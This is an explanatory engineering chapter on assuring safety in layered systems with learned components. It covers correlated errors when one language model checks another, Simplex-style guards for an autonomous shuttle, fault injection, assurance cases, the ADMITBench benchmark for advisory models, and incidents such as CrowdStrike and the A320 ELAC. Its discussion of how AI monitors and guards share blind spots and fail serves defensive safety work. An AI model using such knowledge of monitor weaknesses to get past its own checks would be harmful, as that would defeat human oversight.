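Engineers have long hoped to make layers independent by having different people build them. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same requirements, and the system takes a majority vote of the results. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more.

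Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if failures were independent. In the worst case, a version from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from California failed on all of them too. If their failures had been independent, they would probably have shared none. The Californian program was right on 99.9 percent of all tests, but as a backup it would not have corrected any of the Virginian program's failures.

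Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people working separately get them wrong in similar ways. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, one task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, in which case the angle at any of them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson do not attribute these faults to the requirements. They tested only one application and caution that the result may not extend to others.

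A backup that is an exact copy gives no protection against a design fault. On its first flight, in June 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical navigation computers running the same software. The software came from Ariane 4, and it converted a value related to horizontal speed into a number format too small for the values produced by Ariane 5's faster trajectory. The backup computer shut down first, and the active one followed for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later. The rocket swerved and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. The second computer would have helped if a random hardware fault had disabled the first.

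### How often language models make the same mistake

Designers who use one language model to check another also hope that the two will make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had built them, which is a problem for anyone who wants to pair the two best models. After adjustment for accuracy, having the same developer raised the agreement by only about two percentage points, so using a checker from another company removes little of the overlap in errors.

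Voting does not remove shared errors either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law*, a 2026 benchmark of legal questions, found that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but many models often gave the same wrong answer, which won the vote.

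Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the overlap as an effective number of independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, n is about 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. People disagreed about many of the items, so some of these "errors" may be matters of opinion. But the models also had only about two effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

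Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. The pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3 percent. The count is small, and some of the problems may be faulty, because a wrong answer key makes every model look wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) lists flawed questions as one possible cause of shared errors, along with shared training biases and misconceptions.

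For two models, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact rate at which both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the joint rate for independent errors, and ρ is the correlation. If one model accepts 10 percent of false claims and the other accepts 5 percent, the joint rate is 0.5 percent with no correlation and 2.5 percent with a correlation of 0.3. The effect is proportionally much larger when errors are rare. For the earlier pair of guards that each miss one danger in 10,000, a correlation of only 0.01 would raise the joint rate from one in 100 million to about one in a million.

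Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors when nobody knows the right answers. A tester asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "we have paid this invoice" and "we have not paid this invoice". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The test misses cases where both models consistently choose the wrong side, so passing it doesn't show that they are right.

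All these tests had models answer questions, and a model that checks another's actions may share more or fewer of its mistakes. The results still give designers good reason not to multiply two models' error rates to estimate how often both will fail.

### Separate the generator from the checker

Language models have also made it easy to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this. If one model writes every version, its misconceptions will probably appear in all of them.

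For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners about using AI to develop software. One of them, a telecom architect, argued that AI-generated code and the guardrails around it should come from separate AI systems, for the same reason that a programmer should not write the only tests of their own code. Otherwise, the architect said, "you test what you implemented and not what you should."

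This is a sensible principle, but the interview doesn't show how well it works, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that changing the supplier makes only a small difference. It seems better to give the checker different information and a different job. For example, the payment agent can read the invoice while its checker reads the company's ledger. The checker's developers can work from the hazard analysis instead of the agent's specification and collect their own test cases. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately, but they all solved the same problem from the same document.

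### What diversity is still good for

Because programs can fail on the same inputs, their failure rates can't simply be multiplied, but a second program can still help a great deal. In Knight and Leveson's published counts, on average, a single version failed on about 700 of the million tests, and a pair of versions failed together on 13. The second version therefore removed about 98 percent of the failures, although there would have been fewer than one shared failure per pair if the versions had failed independently.

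Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, point out that Airbus aircraft have flown for years with diverse flight control software, apparently without a critical failure where Airbus used that diversity. The faulty algorithm in the Qantas dive had no diverse backup. But the average benefit of diversity is a poor guide to the benefit for a particular pair of programs, such as the two that shared 323 failures.

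Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest using diverse AI layers to support a more modest claim, that they reduce demands on an assured backup. In the example with the blind spot, a backup behind the model alone would face a dangerous proposal every four days of continuous running. Adding the checker and the fallback would reduce this to about one every ten weeks. If this estimate is somewhat too optimistic, passengers get more hard stops than expected, but the safety claim still rests on the backup.

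### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is justified. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. Its required failure rate was no more than one in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults at all.

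Littlewood and Rushby ask a different question about each channel. For the complex channel, A, they ask how often it fails on a demand. For the simple one, B, they ask how likely it is to contain any fault that could ever cause a critical failure. The argument has three steps:

1. The two channels can fail together only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does.
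3. B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands. A difficult demand can make A fail, but it cannot make B more likely to contain a fault.

The probability that both fail is therefore at most

p_A × p_B

where p_A is A's probability of failure on a demand and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect. If p_A is one in 1,000 and p_B is one in 100, the result is one in 100,000. Two ordinary channels do not satisfy the third step, because a difficult demand makes both of them more likely to fail.

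Proofs, reviews and tests can all support a low value of p_B, but a single critical failure in testing destroys the claim of perfection. The channels can also share a deeper fault, such as a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for this:

C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a conservative value for C, based on a limit that British nuclear assessors place on such claims. The total then becomes 2 × 10⁻⁵. Cutting p_B tenfold, to one in 1,000, lowers the total only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, because the shared faults remain.

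Assessors' beliefs about A and B can also be linked. An assessor who sees A fail in testing may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so lose confidence in B as well. Littlewood and Rushby use C to cover this. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later return to the problem in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

As with ASIL decomposition, the shuttle's emergency brake can support only a narrow claim. It doesn't stop for cyclists who come from the side, so p_B is 1 for the claim "never hit anyone", but p_B might be small for "never drive into a solid object straight ahead".

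Suppose the narrow claim covers 80 percent of the accidents in the blind-spot example, and there is a 1 percent chance that the brake is imperfect. The accident rate falls from 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. A brake that was certain to be perfect would lower it only to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, so the designers should focus on the other 20 percent of accidents. A second channel that can stop the shuttle also adds its own false alarms.

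### Give the guard its own picture

The shuttle's largest shared fault is probably its perception, because the rule checker uses the model's picture of the road. Waymo's path checker may have a similar weakness. Perception Simplex, which Bansal and colleagues extend in their newer design, gives the guard a separate picture built from lidar. A conventional algorithm groups the lidar points into objects without trying to identify them. Detection is guaranteed for any obstacle that satisfies

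y ≥ kx + b

where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Lidar beams spread apart with distance, so a distant object has to be taller for enough beams to hit it.

Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.2 metres for the shuttle. At 12.5 metres, the clear distance it needs at full speed, the guarantee covers anything at least 0.45 metres tall. That includes a standing toddler but not a person lying in the road. If the person's body is 0.25 metres high, the guarantee applies only within 2.5 metres, and the shuttle can stop in that distance only at 3.4 m/s or slower. The lidar may well detect the person sooner, but designers cannot rely on that in the safety argument. They therefore have to choose the smallest obstacle they want to protect, and that choice sets the top speed.

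When the model misses a critical obstacle, Perception Simplex brakes to a full stop. It has no lane information, so it may also stop unnecessarily for a car parked beside the road.

### When a guard may use the model's output

Synergistic Simplex is meant to prevent these needless stops by letting the model and the guard exchange information. When a proposal breaks a constraint, the guard sends that constraint to the model, which then makes a new proposal. If that proposal also fails, the guard brakes.

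The guard uses some of the model's output, which safety standards normally forbid. Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a diagram of functions, with arrows showing where a fault in one can spread to another. They then examine how each function relates to the obstacle detector whose faults the guard protects against.

| Relation to the model's obstacle detector | Example | May the guard use it? |
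|---|---|---|
| Independent: no path between them in either direction | Lane detection | Yes |
| Upstream: feeds the obstacle detector | Image preprocessing | No, because one fault could defeat both detectors |
| Downstream: depends on the obstacle detector | Route planning | No, because it creates a loop that the proof does not cover |

With lane information, the guard brakes for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores those farther away. Bansal and colleagues prove that if lane detection is correct, the guard still protects against every failure of the model's obstacle detector that Perception Simplex covered.

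They tested the design in a driving simulator with a parked obstacle that the model had missed, using ten runs for each case.

| System | Obstacle in lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Nothing hit the obstacle beside the lane, so the guards' stops there were unnecessary. In a separate simulator, which let the model plan again after a warning, the vehicle got past an obstacle in its lane and finished the route in 29 of 39 runs.

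These results support the claim that lane information prevents needless stops. They are much weaker evidence of safety, because the tests assumed that lane detection was always correct, and lane detection errors are a new source of danger. If the model misses a pedestrian and also misplaces the lane boundary, the guard may detect her with its lidar but place her in the next lane. It would then release the throttle instead of braking, whereas Perception Simplex would have stopped.

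Bansal and colleagues argue that this case was already outside the guarantee, because a vehicle with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. They call the added risk marginal, but under their own formula it can be large. Suppose lane detection and obstacle detection are both faulty. A lane fault alone causes an accident 20 percent of the time, an undetected obstacle causes one 90 percent of the time, and the lane fault makes the guard miss the obstacle half the time. The probability of an accident is then 20 percent with Perception Simplex, 56 percent with Synergistic Simplex and 92 percent with no guard.

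How much this matters depends on how often the two faults coincide. Two functions can meet the definition of "independent" and still fail together, because the definition rules out a path from one to the other but not a third function that feeds both. In the simulator, lane and obstacle detection were outputs of the same neural network and used the same sensors, so low sun or a dirty lens could easily disrupt both at once. The shuttle would be safer if it took the lane boundaries from a map of its fixed route and a separate positioning system.

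Three other assumptions would also cause trouble on a street:

- All obstacles are stationary. A pedestrian 1 metre outside the lane can walk into it in less than a second, so releasing the throttle may not be enough.
- Sensors never fail. The lidar in the tests also took only two readings a second, and the shuttle would travel 4 metres between them.
- The proof treats a second proposal as if it arrived instantly. If the model needs another 0.1 seconds, the shuttle has moved 0.8 metres, and the guard has to allow for that.

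Bansal and colleagues note that the guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away, which suits a highway with separated traffic better than the shuttle's street.

### Estimate the blind spot

The 5 percent blind spot in the opening example was an assumption. To measure the real one, a company could record dangerous proposals during trials and count how many the checker missed. If the checker caught 60 in a row, the company could rule out a blind spot of 5 percent with about 95 percent confidence, because 0.95⁶⁰ is less than 0.05. At one dangerous proposal every 100 hours, collecting 60 would take 6,000 hours.

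Showing that the shared blind spot is much smaller would take an impractical amount of data. A vehicle ten times safer than American drivers would have about 3 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents an hour. To match that rate if every accident in the example were fatal, the shared blind spot could contain no more than three in a million dangerous proposals. Ruling out a larger blind spot would take about a million recorded proposals, or 100 million hours.

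The method also requires a way to recognise dangerous proposals without relying on the model or the checker. If the company searches its logs using the model's own picture of the road, it will not count a proposal to drive into a pedestrian the model failed to detect. A safety driver or a separate sensor can supply the missing cases. Simulation can produce dangerous proposals much faster, but only of the kinds engineers think to simulate.

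Designers can instead follow the nuclear assessors and set a minimum value for shared faults, based on the evidence they have. Better test scores for the individual layers should not lower the total below that value. To lower that minimum, they would have to remove something the layers share, such as a sensor or a set of training images.

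## Test the boundaries, argue the case and keep it valid after changes

Any estimate of what the layers achieve together assumes that each one still meets its contract when adjacent layers fail. Engineers can test this assumption with *fault injection*, deliberately causing failures and observing how the whole system responds.

### Break each boundary on purpose

The shuttle's test plan could start with six faults.

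| Fault injected | Expected response | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A range sensor keeps repeating "40 metres" with fresh time stamps | The intake layer notices that the second sensor disagrees, and the shuttle slows | The shuttle holds 8 m/s toward a wall |
| A camera loses power between junctions | The shuttle continues to the next stop at 2 m/s | The model keeps driving on the last image |
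| The model's answer arrives 0.05 seconds late | The system discards it, and the fallback brakes | The system pairs the answer with the next set of readings |
| The model proposes 8 m/s with a wall 6 metres ahead | The rule checker lowers the speed or calls the fallback | The command reaches the motor before the verdict does |
| The rule checker's program stops | The watchdog triggers the fallback | The motor carries on at the last approved speed |
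| The fallback takes over at the last permitted moment | The shuttle stops short of the obstacle | The shuttle touches it |

The last test takes the most preparation, because testers have to make every delay as long as the contracts allow. They put a foam block in the road, give the switch a reading of 12.5 metres that is already 0.1 seconds old, and make the model accelerate at 2 m/s² until the fallback takes over. With the figures used so far, the shuttle should stop about 2 centimetres short of the block. If the fallback needs another 0.1 seconds to start, the shuttle hits the block at about 2.5 m/s.

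A test that called the fallback from 20 metres away would pass with or without that extra delay. Real brakes also vary by far more than 2 centimetres, so the harder test would probably lead the designers to add a larger margin. They should run that test on the shuttle's own computer with the model at full load, since a simulator may not reproduce the delays that shared memory causes.

The payment agent needs similar tests. Testers can disconnect the log or make the rule file unreadable, and in both cases no money should leave the company.

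### Why separate tests are not enough

Suppose the intake layer discards a damaged set of range readings and sends the rule checker an empty list of obstacles. The intake layer passes its own tests because no bad data got through. The rule checker also passes its tests because it correctly treats a road with no obstacles as clear. Together, though, the two layers report a clear road when the sensor data was unusable. The contract between them should have distinguished "no obstacles" from "no information", but neither team had a reason to notice that it didn't.

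Faults can also combine over time, as the two spikes did in the Qantas dive. Six faults make 36 ordered pairs, counting repeats. If the second fault can start at any of 20 moments after the first, that makes 720 tests, or 12 hours of simulation at one minute each. Adding a third fault in the same way makes 86,400 tests, which would take 60 days. Engineers can therefore test pairs fairly thoroughly, but have to use the hazard analysis to choose among longer sequences.

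The National Academies recommend a separate verification team that collects its own data for each learned component. They add that several teams could write the requirements independently, and that good agreement between them would be an important sign that the requirements are valid. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests some caution about such agreement, since people working separately often overlook the same cases. Disagreement would be more informative, because at least one team must be wrong.

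The separate team should also look for shortcuts the model has learned. The National Academies describe a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. Testers can find such shortcuts by changing the background of an image and checking whether the answer changes.

### Test advice with ADMITBench

A language model's advice can lead to harm even when the model doesn't control any equipment. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test models that advise industrial plant operators. It judges the proposed action separately from the diagnosis, because a model can identify a fault correctly and then recommend something dangerous.

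The model receives the plant's state, the alarms, the relevant procedures, warnings about suspect sensors, and a level of authority. At the lowest level, it may explain and suggest checks. At the next, it may propose limited corrections for a person to approve, and at the highest, it may propose actions within a fixed operating range. Software turns the model's answer into a structured record, which goes through seven tiers.

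| Tier | Question | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Is the record complete and valid? | Gate |
| T1 | Does it rest on current, trustworthy evidence? | Gate |
| T2 | Does it address the hazard well enough to justify the action, or pass the decision upward? | Gate |
| T3 | Do the procedures and the model's authority allow the action? | Gate |
| T4 | Would the plant stay within safe limits for a set period? | Gate |
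| T5 | How useful is the action compared with other acceptable ones? | Ranking only |
| T6 | Can a reviewer reconstruct the verdict? | Audit only |

Suppose a reactor is losing its cooling. A model that relies on a flow meter marked as suspect fails at T1, even if it identifies the fault and its advice would have worked. A model that cannot identify the fault can still pass every gate if it recommends that the operator hold and verify.

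A record that fails any gate gets no score at all. The others get

0.15s₁ + 0.15s₂ + 0.20s₃ + 0.30s₄ + 0.20s₅

where s₁ to s₅ are scores between 0 and 1 for tiers T1 to T5. This avoids the problem with weighted rules, where minor successes can outweigh a serious violation. The plant's profile, a set of files that people write for each plant, fixes the period for T4, so a model cannot choose a short one that ends before the reactor overheats. Fixed rules and simulations decide the gates, without a language model as judge.

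The combined score could still mislead a buyer. If one model passes the gates in 10 of 100 cases and averages 0.9 on those, while another passes in 90 and averages 0.8, the first has the higher average but is a much worse adviser. Misra and colleagues therefore treat the score as secondary and ask testers to publish the failures at each gate.

No results exist yet for any model, and Misra and colleagues list model evaluations as future work. The August 2026 release contains the software and two plant profiles, one for a cooled chemical reactor and one for a distillation column. The same project produced both profiles, so it is unclear how well the method would transfer to other plants. Misra and colleagues plan to try the method on the Tennessee Eastman process, a well-known simulated chemical plant, and would count any necessary change to the common software as evidence against their claim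 that the method transfers.

### The shuttle's assurance case

To use test results, an assessor needs to know which claim each one supports. An *assurance case* shows this by breaking a claim about the whole system into smaller claims and giving evidence for each. The National Academies cite UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, as a good example because it requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim.

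The shuttle's top claim might be that it has no more than 3 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per hour on its approved route and in approved conditions, which would make it ten times safer than American drivers. The claims beneath it cover the layers and the boundaries between them.

| Claim | Main evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Intake layer: readings are genuine, at most 0.1 seconds old and within approved conditions | Tests with forged and delayed data | Fog that the detector does not recognise |
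| Bounded inference: the model returns a command within its limits, or none | Timer and range tests | A mistake about units |
| Rule checker: every command it passes leaves room to stop in the picture it receives | A proof and a code review | A flaw in the operating system |
| Fallback: the shuttle stops within 10.4 metres of a takeover | Brake tests and maintenance records | Worn tyres |
| Boundary: every command to the motor goes through the checker | Wiring inspection and fault injection | A diagnostic port |
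| Boundary: the model cannot delay the checker | Timing tests under load, or a separate computer | A larger model |
| Boundary: the picture shows every obstacle that matters | Recorded trials and a separate range sensor | A cyclist approaching from the side |

The last claim is the weakest. Practical trials can rule out a shared blind spot of 5 percent, but for the top claim to hold, the blind spot must be no larger than about three in a million. The excellent proof for the rule checker cannot compensate for this gap, because the top claim depends on every row holding.

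An assessor should therefore reject the top claim as it stands. The designers have good support for the narrower claim that the shuttle will not drive into a stationary solid object at least 0.45 metres tall in its lane. For the other hazards, they can lower the speed, avoid junctions or add sensors, and they should state what risk remains. The company should also pay someone outside the project to look for ways to defeat each claim, because people writing a case may be tempted to collect only favourable evidence.

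### Measure whether the claims still hold

UL 4600 also calls for *safety performance indicators*. Each indicator pairs a claim in the assurance case with a measurement and a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is probably false, even if there have been few or no accidents.

Suppose the case includes the claim that the model's picture omits a solid object in the shuttle's lane no more than once per 1,000 hours. The company can count these omissions using the range sensor. A fleet of 100 shuttles running 12 hours a day logs 8,400 hours a week, so the company should expect about eight omissions. If they occur independently and the claim still holds, 15 or more would occur in only about one week in 40. One such week justifies an investigation, and two in a row would justify slowing the whole fleet.

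It would take far too long to check the shuttles' safety by waiting for accidents. If they only just met their target, this fleet would average one fatal accident in 76 years. If the true rate were ten times higher, several people would probably die before anyone could tell from the accident record.

An indicator cannot count events that its sensor misses. The range sensor does not detect cyclists who approach from the side, so the company also needs people to review a random sample of recordings and follow up on passengers' reports. If reported near misses increase while the indicators stay normal, the indicators are probably measuring the wrong things.

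The National Academies find that detectors for novel inputs and for departures from the approved conditions depend on the training data having varied in all the ways that will matter, which nobody can check before deployment. Engineers can test a detector on unusual objects held out of the training data, but the result is useful only if future surprises resemble those objects.

### A change can break another layer's assumption

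The National Academies expect learned systems to keep changing. On an open street, the shuttle will meet vehicles and objects that its developers never anticipated, so the company has to collect new data and retrain the model. But the retrained version has no failure-free hours of its own, and the old version's hours count as evidence only as far as engineers can argue that the two behave alike.

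Changes outside the model can be just as disruptive.

| Change | Assumption it can break |
|---|---|
| A larger model | The checker finishes on time even though it shares memory with the model |
| A rule against crossing a solid line | Few shuttles need a remote operator at once, because more of them now wait behind parked vans |
| A new camera | The margin on distance estimates is wide enough, because it came from the old camera's images |
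| A street with a 10 percent downhill slope | The fallback stops the shuttle within 10.4 metres, when it now needs about 13 |
| A speed limit of 10 m/s instead of 8 | Lidar detects every obstacle at least 0.45 metres tall in time, when the guarantee now starts at 0.56 metres |

In every row, the changed part could pass its own tests. Before a change, engineers should list each contract that depends on the changed part, directly or through another layer, and repeat the boundary tests for those contracts. This is slow, and a company that retrains its model every week will be tempted to skip it. A backup guard with its own sensor helps, because much of the evidence for the guard remains valid when the model changes.

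### CrowdStrike's 21st field

Companies often test settings and other content less strictly than program code. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a file that told its software which suspicious activity to look for. The file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines and hospitals had to cancel flights and appointments.

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, traced the crash to a mismatch between two parts of its software. The definition behind the file had 21 input fields, but the program that used it supplied only 20 values. This did no harm while files accepted anything in the 21st field, but the new file was the first to require a particular value there. The program tried to read the missing value from beyond the end of its data and crashed, taking the whole computer down because it ran in the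 core of Windows. The tool that checked files before release was also designed on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many computers were crashing every time they started, and staff had to repair them by hand. The company had released the file to all its customers at once, though it released new versions of the program itself in stages.

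The shuttle's maps, speed limits and rule files are content of this kind. The company should send a new file to one parked shuttle first, then to a few in service, and only later to the fleet. Testers should also give the checker a file with a missing field. The checker should reject it, and the shuttle should either stay parked or continue with the last valid file if that file is still safe to use.

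### The A320 software that airlines had to remove

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), a site that republishes the American investigators' records. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigator BEA, reports that the drop lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably occurred while control was switching between two of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs).

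Four weeks later, Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) warned airlines that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when running software standard L104. Earlier standards on the same hardware were not affected. In the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to return to the previous standard, L103+, before the next flight. This took about three hours per aircraft. Mechanics could load the old software on some aircraft but had to replace both computers on others. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and fewer than 100 still needed the work when Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* appeared.

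L104 was itself a safety improvement. AeroMorning reports that it was meant to reduce the risk of losing control in flight. It supported a programme that, according to Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026), brings features inspired by the newer A350 to older aircraft types and goes beyond what regulators require.

The cause is still uncertain. The American investigation was continuing in August 2026. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued that July, still calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". It keeps the ban on L104 for the affected aircraft but lets airlines install approved standards besides L103+.

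*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how new software can make old hardware vulnerable. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor. Aircraft designers mainly rely on redundant channels, which can outvote a corrupted one, but software can add its own protection. The A380's landing gear software, which Daniels helped develop, kept three copies of each critical value, one with every bit inverted. If a particle damaged one copy, the software could detect this and restore the value from the other two.

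Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that had too little protection of this kind. If so, the older software had been compensating for a weakness in the hardware, and the new function was designed as if that weakness did not exist. A boundary test that flipped bits in the new function's data might have exposed the problem before any aircraft flew with the new software.

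Responsibility may also have been split between companies. A mailing-list post, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, cites a Reuters report in which Thales, the maker of the computer, said the function in question depended on software it was not responsible for. A contract between two layers needs a named owner on each side, especially when different companies build them.

Airlines recovered quickly because an approved earlier version was available and still worked with the rest of the aircraft. The shuttle company should likewise keep its last approved model, rules and settings as a complete set, and practise restoring it. This won't always be possible, for example if the company has since replaced the cameras and the old model can't use the new images.

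### What assessors can rely on now

In a paper on architecture for aircraft with learned functions, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) observed that the aviation literature contains relatively little guidance on how the choice of architecture makes a system easier or harder to assure. Standards bodies are now working on such guidance, but most of the new documents were still drafts in early December 2026.

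| Document | Status | What it asks of the architecture |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324 / ARP6983, for aviation | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 | A clear boundary around the model, and no learned functions above Level C |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, for functional safety in general | In development; its part on examples was a committee draft in April 2026 | Guidance on architectures, including conventional safety functions around AI |
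| EASA's proposed AI specifications | Proposal of November 2025 | A defined operating domain, human oversight and monitoring in service |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 | A choice of three architectural options, none of them compulsory |

EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the European group writing ED-324 with the American body SAE, gives the planned date. The two groups had earlier aimed for June 2026, and the first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, describes a standard covering only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers must treat each model and its data processing as one bounded unit and still carry out the usual hazard assessment for the aircraft.

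If that assessment assigns the model a level above C, designers cannot use the draft standard. Level C is for failures classed as major, so the draft offers no way to approve a model whose mistakes could be catastrophic. Designers would have to give the critical function to a conventional guard, as F3269 does, and show that the guard protects the aircraft from anything the model might do.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 should eventually go further than TR 5469 in covering such guards. ISO/IEC titles the first part "Requirements", and BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* states that the second part will cover architectures and the use of conventional safety functions to keep an AI system safe.

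EASA's rules are also unfinished. Its November 2025 proposal covers AI trustworthiness in general. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply it to each area of aviation. A separate concept paper extends EASA's guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human user present. Comments on that paper closed on 12 August 2026 (EASA, 2026).

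EASA (2026), a conference paper on the agency's approach, sets out a principle for AI tools used by aviation organisations that would also be useful in other fields. A tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool needs approval to a level that matches the risk. For a layered system, the most important requirement is that the check be independent, which rules out a checker that uses the model's own perception of the road.

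For the conventional layers, assessors can apply F3269 to an aircraft's monitors and fallback, IEC 61508 or ISO 26262 to electronic protection, and UL 4600 to the structure of the safety case. They have no comparable basis for trusting the model. The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their training discounts rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions.

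The National Academies propose redesigning these components to maintain verified accuracy throughout their approved conditions. They also want each component to report its uncertainty, so that the system can respond by slowing down or gathering more information. Both changes would make the shuttle safer, and a well-calibrated warning could trigger the fallback earlier. But engineers would still have to verify the accuracy and the warnings on rare events, where they have the least data. Until they can, an assessor should base the safety claim on what the guards can do without the model.
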